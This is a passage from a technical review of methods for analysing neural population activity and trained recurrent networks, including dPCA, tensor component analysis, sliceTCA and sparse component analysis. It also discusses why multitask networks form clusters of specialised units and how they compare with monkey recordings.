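The minimisation has a closed-form solution. With no limit on the number of components, the best product $F_\phi D_\phi$ is given by the ordinary regression of $X_\phi$ on $X$. Running PCA on the predictions of that regression gives the best solution for any smaller number of components. The readout has to be linear, but the method makes few assumptions about how activity depends on a variable, since each stimulus value has its own average and the averages may follow any curve.

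Kobak and colleagues stress that a linear readout that separates the variables need not exist. In a network, however, one can exist simply because there are far more units than population states to separate. Twelve population states in a 256-dimensional space, for example, will usually be linearly independent, so a decoder can reproduce any labels, including random ones. Using many time points makes this harder, because the same decoder has to work at all of them. Still, a clean separation is more convincing if it also holds for trials or conditions left out of the fit, or if shuffling the labels removes it.

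### Results from recordings and from trained networks

The best-documented results come from animals. Kobak and colleagues analysed 832 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that felt two vibrations three seconds apart and reported which had the higher frequency. The first vibration had one of six frequencies, each combined with both decisions. Many single neurons mixed stimulus and decision, but linear projections of the population activity separated the two almost completely. The dPCA components captured almost as much variance as the same number of ordinary principal components.

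About 90 per cent of the variance was condition-independent. The two variables the experimenters controlled or scored therefore explained only a small part of the neurons' activity, and most earlier analyses had left out the rest. The stimulus also had three separate components, active during the first vibration, the delay and the second vibration, so information about the first frequency moved between directions in the space of neural activity during the trial. The published version of the method, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016), covers four datasets from different species, cortical areas and tasks.

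Researchers have rarely run dPCA on trained networks. One example is *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory*, which applied it to human EEG recordings and to an LSTM trained on the 2-back task. In this task, each item in a series is compared with the item two positions earlier, so the network has to remember an item through one comparison before using it in the next. The researchers used six stimuli, grouped delay-period activity by stimulus, and fitted separate components for items being held for later and items about to be used.

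In each set of the network's components, the directions that distinguished the stimuli reversed as an item's priority changed. This reversal could keep a waiting item in memory without letting it interfere with the current comparison. The EEG data also contained evidence of a change of code, though it differed in some respects from the network's. The two systems are thus loosely similar in that both recode an item when its priority changes, but this does not establish that they use the same mechanism.

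Little published evidence shows how the variance of trained networks divides between time, stimulus and decision, so the 90 per cent figure from monkeys has no established counterpart in networks. The selection of neurons also makes such comparisons harder. *Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system* used dPCA on recordings from 479 prefrontal and 365 striatal neurons, with time, movement sequence and certainty as the variables. Before the analysis, the researchers removed neurons that never showed a significant effect of sequence. This is reasonable for a study of sequences, but it raises the share of variance that sequence explains, so a fair comparison would have to apply the same filter to the network's units.

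### Tasks with unmatched conditions

The split into effects assumes that there is activity for every combination of the labelled variables. *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain*, for example, uses four levels of visual contrast and two outcomes, hit or miss, so the analysis requires eight averages per neuron. Mice make enough mistakes to provide trials for all eight combinations, but a well-trained network may not. If it always chooses the stronger stimulus, it never chooses right when the left stimulus is stronger, and half the combinations of stronger side and choice have no trials.

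The vibration task avoids this difficulty because the decision depends on both frequencies. Among the reference network's twenty tasks, the matching tasks also avoid it. Each direction of the first stimulus occurs on both matching and non-matching trials, so a researcher can separate the remembered direction from the decision even if the network makes no errors.

Analysing several tasks together is harder because the researcher can only use variables that all the tasks share. For example, a DM 1 trial has two stimulus directions and a difference in strength, but a Go trial has only one direction, so it has no value for the difference in strength. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* could analyse recordings from three tasks together because all of them used the same target locations. Its labels were the task, the location and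 their interaction.

Even with a full grid, the result depends on the researcher's choice of labels. For example, a unit recorded in the Go and Anti tasks might have an activity of 1 whenever the network responds to the right and 0 whenever it responds to the left.

| | Stimulus right | Stimulus left | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Anti | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

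Neither the stimulus nor the task has an effect on average, so all of the variance falls into the interaction, even though the unit simply encodes response direction. If the researcher had labelled the trials by response direction instead of stimulus, the same unit would have shown a pure response effect, and a unit that encodes the stimulus would have ended up in the interaction. A large interaction term can therefore mean that the network combines the variables in a complicated way, or just that the labels omit the relevant variable.

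Trials must also be aligned in time. In the delayed tasks, the memory period varies in length, so the response begins at different times across trials. Averaging by time from the start of the trial would therefore mix activity from the memory and response periods. The usual remedies are to analyse one delay length at a time or to align each task period separately, but aligning periods works only if the tasks contain the same ones.

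### Tensor component analysis

Averaging over trials, as dPCA does, removes any change from one trial to the next. For an animal or a network that is learning, that change may be the main interest. Tensor component analysis (TCA), which mathematicians know as the canonical polyadic or PARAFAC decomposition, keeps trials as a dimension of their own. It approximates the activity of unit $i$ at time $t$ on trial $k$ by

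$$x_{itk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_i^{(r)}\, v_t^{(r)}\, w_k^{(r)}$$

Each of the $R$ components has three factors. The unit factor $u$ gives each unit's weight in the component, the time factor $v$ gives the component's time course within a trial, and the trial factor $w$ gives its strength on each trial. A component's strength can change from trial to trial, but its unit weights and time course stay the same.

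Take two units, two moments and three trials. One component has the unit factor (2, 1), the time factor (0, 1) and the trial factor (1, 2, 3), so it appears only late in the trial and grows as the trials go on. A constant component has the factors (1, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their sum is:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, early | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1, late | 3 | 5 | 7 |
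| Unit 2, early | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit 2, late | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The entry 7, for instance, is $2 \times 1 \times 3$ from the growing component plus $1 \times 1 \times 1$ from the constant one. In an example this small, the factors contain more numbers than the table, but for large arrays they contain far fewer. An array of 256 units, 100 time steps and 1,000 trials has 25.6 million entries, and one component describes a pattern in it with 1,356 numbers.

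For interpretation, TCA has the advantage over PCA that its factors are usually unique, apart from order and scale, without having to be perpendicular. PCA chooses among equally good descriptions by requiring perpendicular axes, but there is no reason to expect the network's activity to be organized along such axes. Kruskal showed that TCA's factors are unique if $k_u + k_v + k_w \geq 2R + 2$. Here $k_u$ is the largest number such that any $k_u$ of the unit factors are linearly independent, and $k_v$ and $k_w$ are defined the same way for the time and trial factors. In the example, all three are 2 and $R = 2$, so both sides equal 6 and no other pair of components gives the same table.

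If the two components had the same time factor, $k_v$ would be 1 and the condition would fail. The array would then be a single table of units by trials, scaled differently over time, and many pairs of factors would fit it equally well. TCA can therefore separate two components only if they differ in their units, their time courses and how they vary over trials.

A common algorithm holds two sets of factors fixed, finds the third by linear regression, and cycles through the three sets until the fit stops improving. Different random starts may lead to different solutions, so researchers repeat the fit and check whether they get the same factors. They also have to choose the number of components, $R$. Unlike in PCA, a three-component solution may not contain the two-component solution, so a component that appears at only one value of $R$ deserves some suspicion.

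### Activity over the course of training

Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales*, brought TCA to wide attention as a way of studying changes over many trials. Alongside recordings from animals, they analysed a recurrent network whose learning they controlled throughout. The network received a noisy input and had to report whether its average was positive or negative. Backpropagation adjusted the network's weights from trial to trial, and the researchers arranged its activity from all of training in an array indexed by unit, time and trial.

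One component was enough to describe the main change. Its unit factor divided the units into two groups, one for positive and one for negative inputs. The time factor grew during the trial, as expected of a network that adds up evidence. The trial factor had opposite signs for the two kinds of trial, and its size increased as the network learned. So the network improved mainly by strengthening one pattern of activity, with no sign that it built one mechanism early and replaced it later.

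This is a clear success, but the case is easy. The correct answer has only two values and the task never changes, so we would expect few components. The twenty-task network learns its tasks together and at different speeds, so a trial factor might show when each pattern emerges and in which tasks. The trials would first need a common time axis.

*Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues, 2025) reports an online project, open to anyone, that trained networks to locate a pure tone from the difference in its phase between the two ears. The networks are feedforward with three layers, and the units in the middle layer emit spikes, brief all-or-nothing events like those of real neurons. The project used TCA to explore the spiking and to compare several trained networks. Nonnegative TCA, which allows no factor below zero, suits such data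 because spike counts cannot be negative. Its components can only add to one another, so they are easier to interpret as groups of units active at particular times.

The project's explanation of how the network solves the task came from a different analysis. Project members first suspected that the units detect spikes arriving together from both ears, but a closer examination of the trained model indicated that the network instead subtracts pairs of signals to find the pair that nearly cancels. A model with six parameters reproduced the network's behaviour extremely well. TCA can find which units are active together and when, but both subtraction and coincidence detection could produce such groups, so deciding between them required a model of the computation itself.

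### Sequences and slice tensor component analysis

TCA needs several components to describe some very common patterns of activity. Suppose three units become active one after another, at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the whole sequence is stronger on some trials than on others. This is one pattern with one strength per trial, but each TCA component gives all its units the same time course, so TCA needs three components, one for each unit. It also needs three if a single unit responds at step 1 on the first trial, step 2 on the second and step 3 on the third, even though this is one event that shifts in time.

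Some populations are simpler to describe with patterns across conditions than with patterns across units. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) tested this by arranging the same monkey recordings into different tables. A table with one row per unit has low rank if a few patterns across units explain all the activity, while a table with one row per condition has low rank if the response in every condition is a mixture of a few template responses.

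Linear models show why the two ranks can differ. If $m$ external signals drive the units, each unit's activity is a weighted sum of those signals, so the table by unit has rank at most $m$ however many conditions there are. If instead the population evolves by its own dynamics from a starting state, the state at time $t$ in condition $c$ is $e^{At}\mathbf{x}_c(0)$. When the starting states span only $q$ dimensions, the response in each condition is a weighted sum of the same $q$ patterns across units and time. The table by condition then has rank at most $q$, even if the activity spans many more dimensions of the population state.

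All recordings from primary visual cortex were simplest by neuron, and all recordings from primary motor cortex were simplest by condition. Among existing models of motor cortex, only those in which responses arise from internal dynamics agreed with the motor recordings. The comparison is useful for ruling models out but less informative about the models that pass, since networks with quite different mechanisms may all be simplest by condition.

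Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, combined these arrangements in one method, sliceTCA. Each of its components multiplies one list of numbers by a whole table:

$$x_{itk} \approx \sum_r u_i^{(r)} A_{tk}^{(r)} + \sum_r v_t^{(r)} B_{ik}^{(r)} + \sum_r w_k^{(r)} C_{it}^{(r)}$$

In the first sum, a fixed group of units is active with a time course that can differ on every trial. In the second, the time course is fixed but the units' weights can change from trial to trial, as they would during learning. In the third, each unit has its own time course and only the overall strength varies across trials, so the sequence of three units needs only one component.

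They tested sliceTCA on two hand-built model networks. The first was a layer of linear units with two inputs. One input carried the stimulus through connections that changed over trials, growing stronger for stimuli that called for a response and weaker for the others. The other input, a general signal such as arousal, came through fixed connections but fluctuated in strength. SliceTCA recovered each input as a single component, while PCA and TCA needed substantially more components. The second network was recurrent and produced a different sequence in each condition, along with a few inputs shared by all conditions. SliceTCA separated the sequences from the inputs and removed nearly all of the noise added to the measurements. It did not remove noise that entered through the inputs, because that noise moved the activity along the same directions as the signal. When noise inside the network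 was strong, the method tended to overfit.

These tests show that sliceTCA recovers the kinds of structure it assumes. Neither network had learned a task, so the tests don't measure how often training produces such structure.

The recordings provide some evidence that it occurs in brains. Pellegrino's group tried to predict hand velocity on single trials from the activity of 182 neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching along straight or curved paths. Predictions from 12 ordinary components, with fixed groups of neurons, were worse than predictions from the raw activity, so the discarded part must have contained information about the movement. TCA with 12 components matched the movements better. In a model that mixed types of component, sequences distinguished the reaches, and one component with a fixed time course and changing neural weights was strong just before the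 movement. Its activity then predicted the target of the reach with $R^2 = 0.95$ for straight reaches and 0.91 for curved ones.

SliceTCA uses fewer components than TCA, but each one has many more parameters. For the array of 256 units, 100 steps and 1,000 trials, a TCA component has 1,356 parameters. A sliceTCA component has 26,600 if it describes a sequence, about 100,000 if it describes a fixed group of units, and about 256,000 if it describes a fixed time course. The number of components is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two methods, and prediction of held-out data is a better one. The three types of sliceTCA component are also partly ambiguous, because a plain TCA component can be written as any of them.

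### Decomposing the weights

All these methods describe activity, but learning changes the weights. For an artificial network the researcher can save the weights throughout training and decompose them directly. Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, stacked the recurrent weight matrices from successive trials into one array and asked whether it has the form

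$$W_{ij}^{(k)} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_i^{(r)}\, b_j^{(r)}\, c_k^{(r)}$$

with a small $R$. This is the TCA formula applied to connections from unit $j$ to unit $i$ on trial $k$. If it holds, learning consists in turning a few fixed patterns of connections up or down. A network of 100 units over 500 trials has five million weights in total, which five components would describe with 3,500 numbers.

Turning one pattern up can still change the network's behaviour completely. Their two-unit example has the weights

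$$W^{(k)} = \frac{c_k}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the activation function tanh. With $c_k = 0.5$, any activity dies away, and zero is the only fixed point. Above $c_k = 1$ zero becomes unstable. With $c_k = 2$, the network settles with one unit near 1.9 and the other near −1.9, or the other way round, so it can now remember which of two things happened. A smooth increase in a single number has given the network a memory.

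Gradient training tends to produce such simple changes. The gradient for each recurrent weight is the receiving unit's error signal multiplied by the sending unit's activity, summed over time. If the activity stays within three dimensions, each update has a rank of at most three, whatever the size of the network. The 2023 study derives bounds on the rank of learning as a whole and concludes that low tensor rank arises naturally when the task is low-dimensional. In its numerical test, a recurrent network learned with low tensor rank as it adjusted its reaching skill to a force that pushed the arm off course. A network that learns twenty tasks from scratch might well need more components, and the bounds give no reason to expect otherwise.

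The weights are unknown in animals, so the researchers fitted a recurrent network to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a macaque doing the same task, and held back blocks of time and trials to test it. Letting the weights change freely across trials explained only about 5 per cent more variance than keeping them fixed. A model with five components did about as well as the free-weight model, and for small numbers of components it predicted held-out activity better than TCA or a PCA-like decomposition. Some components followed the reach target and returned to their old strength after the force was removed, while others mostly followed time within the trial and stayed changed.

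Changes in the weights over trials account for only a small part of the activity, and other sets of weights might reproduce the same recordings. The trained network provides more direct evidence because the researchers could examine its actual weights.

### Components that are active at different times

Like dPCA, the newer sparse component analysis (SCA) aims to separate computations, but it does not use labels. *Identifying Interpretable Latent Factors with Sparse Component Analysis* describes how SCA looks for components that are active only part of the time and that occupy perpendicular directions in the population state. Zimnik, An, Ames and colleagues published the full account of SCA in *Neuron* in 2026 (Musacchio 2026, *Sparse component analysis*).

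Penalising activity removes the rotational ambiguity that is a problem in PCA. Suppose one component has an activity of 1 at the first moment and 0 at the second, and another has 0 and then 1. Their absolute activities add up to 2. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, both components have an absolute activity of 0.71 at both moments, and the sum rises to 2.83. The reconstruction is equally good, so penalising the sum selects the unrotated pair. This works well if a network prepares, remembers and responds at different times, but sparsity helps little in separating two computations that both run throughout the trial.

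The researchers applied SCA to motor cortex activity in monkeys that reached or cycled, to imaging data from the worm *C. elegans*, and to an artificial network trained on several tasks. In each case, they report components that helped describe the network's computations. The multitask network is a demanding test because nobody has to decide in advance which variables the tasks share.

### A code that changes direction

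The methods fail in different circumstances, largely because of what each one requires.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it tends to miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| dPCA | Labels, a full grid of conditions, aligned time and the number of components for each variable | Variables without a label, and changes from trial to trial |
| TCA | Aligned trials and the number of components | Sequences, and events that shift in time |
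| SliceTCA | Aligned trials and the number of components of each type | Little of the structure, but its large components can absorb noise |
| Low-tensor-rank learning | Weights, or recordings, from the whole course of learning, and the number of components | Learning that keeps adding new patterns of connections |
| SCA | The number of components and the strength of the penalty | Computations that are active at the same time |

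These requirements matter when a code changes direction between tasks. In the earlier example, the stimulus moved the activity of two units along $(1, 1)$ in task A and along $(1, -1)$ in task B, with a total variance of 2 in each task. If dPCA is run on both tasks with the labels "stimulus" and "task", the stimulus part is the average of the two movements, which lies along $(1, 0)$ and has a variance of 1. The other half of the variance goes to the stimulus-task interaction, along $(0, 1)$. Although dPCA separates the two parts cleanly, neither lies along the direction that carries the stimulus in task A or in task B.

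If the code reverses completely, from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$, the average is zero, and the stimulus would seem to have no effect of its own even though both units respond to it strongly in both tasks. The flip in the 2-back network is a change of this kind. Fitting separate components for waiting and current items kept the two codes from cancelling out.

TCA can represent the change from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$ with two components, one active only in task A and the other only in task B. If the stimulus has the same time course in both tasks, however, Kruskal's condition fails, and a fit with units 1 and 2 as the two components is equally good. Even if the time courses differ and TCA finds the right directions, the researcher has to compare the trial factors with the stimuli to discover that both components carry the same stimulus.

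Fitting the directions separately for each task is often safer. The researcher can then measure how much of the variance in one task is captured by the other task's directions, as Driscoll and colleagues did with ordinary principal components. In the example, the direction from task A captures none of the stimulus variance in task B, which correctly shows that the code has changed. In the complete reversal, the direction from task A captures all of that variance, because $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ lie on the same line. To detect the reversal, the researcher also has to train a decoder on one task and test it on the other, where it would get every stimulus wrong.

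## What decides whether clusters appear

dPCA and tensor decompositions look for directions that can point anywhere in the space of population states. Task variance can only reveal structure that lines up with single units, and whether a network has such structure depends a great deal on its design. Researchers have studied this by keeping the tasks the same and changing the network.

### Clusters in 256 networks

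Yang's group trained 256 networks on the same twenty tasks, one for every combination of five design choices.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Activation function | Softplus, ReLU, tanh, rectified tanh |
| Architecture | Leaky or gated |
| Initial recurrent weights | Diagonal or random orthogonal matrix |
| Penalty on weights | None, or one of three strengths |
| Penalty on activity | None, or one of three strengths |

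ReLU is zero when the drive is negative and equal to the drive otherwise. Like softplus, it has no upper limit. Tanh runs from −1 to 1, and rectified tanh replaces its negative values with zero. In a gated network, each unit has learned gates that control how quickly its activity changes and how strongly it affects other units.

The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest values the search allowed. More than 80 per cent of the softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of the tanh and rectified-tanh networks had two, the minimum, which means many of them may have had no clusters. The other four design choices had much less effect than the activation function.

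However, no leaky network with tanh or rectified tanh learned all twenty tasks. This excludes 64 of the 256 networks, so the results for these two functions come only from gated networks. Gating alone probably doesn't prevent clusters, because the architecture made little difference among softplus and ReLU networks. But clusters might disappear only when a network has both gates and a saturating function. The sweep also has only one network per combination of settings, all with the same random seed, so its averages are more reliable than the result for any single combination.

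The four functions differ in whether activity can be negative and whether it has an upper limit.

| | No upper limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Softplus, ReLU: mostly more than five clusters | Rectified tanh: mostly two |
| Can be negative | Not included | Tanh: mostly two |

Rectified tanh is the most informative case because its activity is never negative, yet it produced few clusters. Yang's group therefore associated clusters with functions that do not saturate, but could not explain why saturation would matter. Testing a function that allows negative activity and has no upper limit would have helped separate the effect of saturation from that of non-negative activity.

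### What a rotation hides

A network without clusters may still keep its tasks apart. Suppose unit 1 varies only in task A and unit 2 only in task B, each with a variance of 1. Their FTVs are +1 and −1. Rotating the population states by 45 degrees gives these covariance matrices:

$$C_A = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_B = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

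Both units now have a variance of 0.5 in both tasks, so both FTVs are 0. Task A still moves the state along one line and task B along a perpendicular one. After a rotation by $\theta$, the FTVs are $\cos 2\theta$ and $-\cos 2\theta$, so a rotation of 30 degrees gives 0.5 and −0.5.

Yang's group used rotation as a baseline. For each network, they drew a random orthogonal matrix, multiplied the population state at every time step by it, and recomputed the task variances and FTVs. This clearly changed the reference networks' histograms. Since a rotation preserves the geometry of the states, the change confirms that these networks' structure is aligned with individual units.

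This step is necessary because a rotation doesn't always move every FTV to zero. Suppose tasks A and B use separate subspaces of $d$ dimensions each, with the same variance in every dimension. After a random rotation, a unit's FTV is distributed as $2X-1$, where $X$ follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $d/2$.

| Dimensions per task | Average size of FTV, ignoring sign | Units above 0.8 or below −0.8 |
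|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.2% |

Representing a direction on a circle linearly takes at least two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. With two dimensions per task, a fifth of the units would look specialised by chance. So if activity is low-dimensional, a few units with extreme FTVs are weak evidence of clusters.

These values help interpret the results of Saha and colleagues, who compared softplus and tanh networks on the Anti and DM 1 tasks. In their softplus network, the average absolute FTV was 0.74, and they classed 74 per cent of units as specialised. That average is higher than a random rotation would give even with one dimension per task, provided the two tasks produce similar total variance. In the tanh network, the average was 0.39, and they classed 30 per cent of units as specialised. A random rotation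 of two separate four-dimensional subspaces would give a similar average, but so could overlapping subspaces. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the histogram, though the ablation test in the same study supports separate subspaces.

### Similar groupings in 48 settings

Driscoll and colleagues had already argued that tanh networks contain the same clusters as other networks, only not along the unit axes. They trained three networks in each of 48 settings, which included softplus, tanh and rectified tanh activations in both leaky and gated networks. They measured how specialised the units were by sparsity, the fraction of entries in the variance matrix that fell below 15 per cent of their unit's maximum. The matrices were sparse in networks whose activity cannot be negative, but not in tanh networks.

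This result places rectified tanh with softplus, whereas the earlier sweep placed it with tanh. The two results need not conflict, because sparsity and the number of clusters are different properties. If each unit took part in three of twenty task periods, chosen at random for each unit, 85 per cent of the entries could be zero without any groups of similar units. Conversely, if half the units had the profile (1, 0.3) across two periods and the other half had (0.3, 1), they would form two distinct clusters with no entry below 15 per cent.

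The two studies also trained their networks differently. Driscoll's group penalised squared activity in all their networks, while the earlier sweep used a penalty on absolute activity and omitted it in a quarter of the networks. Either this difference in training or the different measures could explain the discrepancy over rectified tanh. Computing both measures on the same networks could show which.

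The comparison between tanh and the other activation functions is not perfectly controlled. Driscoll's group trained the tanh networks with a learning rate ten times lower than the others, and gave the leaky networks larger initial weights because their activity otherwise died out during training. These adjustments could partly explain the differences in sparsity.

Driscoll's group claimed that tanh networks have the same clusters as non-negative networks. Their evidence was that correlations between rows of the variance matrix followed a similar pattern in both types of network after training.

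This method can work even when no unit is specialised. If two task periods have the same covariance matrix, each unit has the same variance in both, so the two rows are identical under any rotation of the axes. Periods that use different subspaces will usually have different rows, although a sufficiently even mixture of units can hide the difference, as the 45-degree rotation did.

However, the correlations group task periods, not units. A rotated network may have no groups of units, so "the same clusters" can only mean similar sets of directions, each used in similar task periods. The correlations make this plausible but do not establish it, because equal variances do not guarantee shared directions.

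### Why non-negative units favour their own axes

Driscoll's group attributes the difference between activation functions to interference between the dynamical motifs a network uses to perform its tasks. These motifs are recurring patterns of dynamics that each carry out one computation, such as holding a direction in memory. The group argues that a network has to keep motifs that might disturb each other in perpendicular subspaces to perform well. If activity is penalized and cannot be negative, the perpendicular subspaces with the smallest penalty lie along the axes of individual units.

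The first part of this argument follows from the definition of perpendicular. Two patterns of activity $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are perpendicular if

$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots + a_N b_N = 0$$

If no activity is negative, no product in this sum is negative, so the sum can be zero only if every product is zero. No unit can then be active in both patterns. When activity can be negative, perpendicular patterns can share units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

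A non-negative network can still vary along (1, 1) and (1, −1) by adding a constant baseline to each unit, but the baseline increases activity. If two independent variables $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, the network can either give each variable its own unit or encode them along the two diagonals.

| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Smallest baseline $b$ | Mean total squared activity |
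|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable per unit | $b + s_1$ | $b + s_2$ | 1 | 4 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | $b + (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | $b + (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 6 |

Both codes carry the same information with the same variance, but the rotated one has 50 per cent more squared activity because it needs a higher baseline to stay non-negative when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both at their minimum. If activity may be negative, neither code needs a baseline, and both have a squared activity of 2. A penalty on squared activity therefore favours neither code in a tanh network.

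Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They consider units whose activity is a linear function of independent variables with equal variance and the same symmetric range. If activity cannot be negative and the total variance is fixed, then in every code with the lowest squared activity, each unit carries at most one variable. They extended the theorem to networks that receive only mixtures of the variables, and later corrected that version by adding two assumptions it needs, that the code is linear and that the size of the readout weights is fixed.

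They also tested the idea in simulations. Small linear networks that learned a task with six independent variables gave each variable its own group of units, but only if training required non-negative activity and penalized both activity and weights. In deeper nonlinear networks with nonlinearly transformed inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and the later ones separated the variables. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear computation that the early layers have to perform.

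Sparsity is an unlikely alternative explanation, even though rectified units are often silent. Whittington's group found that penalties for sparsity did not separate the variables, and the two-unit example shows how this can happen. Without a baseline, the absolute activities add up to 2 when each unit codes one variable. In the rotated code, one unit is at 1.41 or −1.41 and the other is at zero, so the sum is only 1.41 and a penalty on absolute activity would favour the mixed code.

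The theorem does not determine how large a cluster should be. Four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the output weight, produce the same combined output and incur the same total penalty as the original. The theorem therefore explains why units specialise, but not why 256 units should form roughly a dozen groups. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) adds that real neurons differ in their constraints, which encourages similarly tuned ones to cluster. The units of the reference network, however, all have the same activation function and time constant.

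The clusters are also hard to explain by the cost of activity. The reference network has clusters even though its loss contains only the output error, and in the 256-network sweep the strength of the activity penalty had little effect on the number of clusters. Gradient training may keep activity low without an explicit penalty, but the theorem does not cover this.

### Variables that never vary together

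Whittington's theorem requires independent variables. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced this with an exact condition for linear networks that reproduce their inputs. What matters most is which extreme values occur together. In the simplest case, with two uncorrelated variables centred on zero, mixing them in one unit saves energy if

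$$b_{mixed}^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

where $b_{mixed}$ is the baseline the mixed unit needs and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the baselines of two separate units. If both variables can reach their minimum at once, $b_{mixed} = b_1 + b_2$ and mixing costs more. If they never do, $b_{mixed}$ can be smaller and mixing may be cheaper. The full condition also takes correlations into account. Separate units are always best if every combination of extreme values occurs, even when the variables are correlated.

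Dorrell's group switched a linear network from separate to mixed units by removing a single data point at a corner of the range. They found a similar pattern in a nonlinear network that was shown an image with one bright pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the data included every combination of region and position, the hidden units separated the two variables. Removing corner combinations mixed them strongly, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not.

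This makes functional clusters hard to explain, because a network performs only one task at a time. Suppose task A has a variable $s_A$ and task B a variable $s_B$, each −1 or 1 during its own task and zero during the other, so the two never reach their minimum together. If each unit has a fixed baseline, mean squared activity is 3 when each unit encodes one variable and 2 with the rotated code, so the theory predicts that units will mix the variables.

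The reference network can avoid part of this activity penalty because its rule input can silence the units that a task does not need. In the example, this lowers the penalty for separate units from 3 to 2, the same as for the rotated code, so some other factor must determine which of the two the network uses.

Interference between tasks could favor clusters. In the rotated code, task B's two states are (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Both have a value of 1 along task A's direction, halfway through the range that task A uses. Any connections that read out this direction therefore receive a constant drive throughout task B, which the network has to cancel. If the tasks use separate units, this drive is zero. The interference part of Driscoll's explanation may therefore matter more for clusters across tasks than the energy part. No experiment has yet separated the two in the twenty-task network by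 varying the penalty on activity and the risk of interference independently.

Clusters can form even when units can have both positive and negative activities. Sikarwar and Zhang's LSTM had eight clusters, and activities in a standard LSTM range from −1 to 1. However, some of those clusters may reflect the inputs.

### Learning tasks in sequence

The networks discussed so far learned all their tasks together, whereas laboratory animals usually learn one task after another. Yang's group therefore also trained networks on seven tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials per task. To avoid favouring one modality, they trained DM 1 and DM 2 in the same block, and did the same with Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2.

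A network trained this way tends to forget earlier tasks, because later training overwrites the weights they depend on. In some networks the group protected those weights with an extra term in the loss:

$$L_{cont} = c \sum_k \Omega_k \left(\theta_k - \tilde{\theta}_k\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is a weight or other parameter, $\tilde{\theta}_k$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $c$ sets the strength of the protection. The importance $\Omega_k$ is large if changes to that parameter greatly reduced the error in earlier tasks. This discourages changes to important weights, so the network has to learn new tasks mainly with the others.

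Protected networks remembered earlier tasks much better but learned the two context-dependent tasks far more slowly. The group had to make the decision tasks easier by increasing the differences in strength tenfold. They analysed only networks that scored above 80 per cent on both context-dependent tasks, which excluded those that ignored the context.

Protection also changed how Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 shared units. In networks trained in sequence without protection, the FTV histogram for the two tasks had three strong peaks, one at each end and one in the middle. With protection, it had one strong peak in the middle and only small ones at the ends. Both groups of networks learned the tasks in sequence, so task order alone cannot explain the difference.

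The likely cause is the restriction on weight changes. The group tested this by training networks in which only some connections could change, and again found mainly a single peak. A network that already has decision-making units may reuse them in both contexts if building a separate group for each would require changing protected weights.

All the sequentially trained networks used ReLU, the kind of activation function that usually produced clusters in the 256-network sweep. A non-negative function without an upper limit is therefore not enough for strong specialisation. The theories of Whittington's and Dorrell's groups describe the most efficient possible code, and a network that cannot freely change its weights may never reach it.

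### The comparison with monkeys

Yang's group compared these histograms with recordings from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements, in two monkeys that performed similar context-dependent tasks. The monkeys' FTV histogram had one broad peak, like that of the protected networks. The group concluded that adult brains may not develop the optimal circuit for a new task even after months of training, because they must also preserve what they learned before.

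Noise weakens this comparison. If it adds a variance of $n$ in both tasks and $S$ is the sum of the unit's true variances, then

$$FTV_{measured} = FTV_{true} \times \frac{S}{S+2n}$$

In the earlier example, where noise halved an FTV of 0.8, $S$ was 1 and $n$ was 0.5. The effect varies from cell to cell. If $S$ ranges from half of $n$ to eight times $n$, a population of completely specialised cells will have measured FTVs with magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.8. The peaks at the ends disappear, and these cells could form a single broad peak with the unspecialised cells around zero. Brains with the three-peaked structure could therefore produce roughly the histogram the group observed.

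The group knew that noise was a problem, so they shuffled the trials between conditions, which removes any real differences, and checked how much variance remained. They merged the 36 conditions into four according to the signs of the motion and colour evidence. If the trials were evenly distributed across conditions, each average then included nine times as many trials and had about a ninth of the noise variance.

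But merging can also remove real signals. For example, a neuron may be more active when motion is strong, regardless of its direction. Its average activity is the same for positive and negative motion, so after merging it has no variance left. If the neuron responds to motion strength in only one of the two contexts, merging removes the kind of specialisation that FTV should detect.

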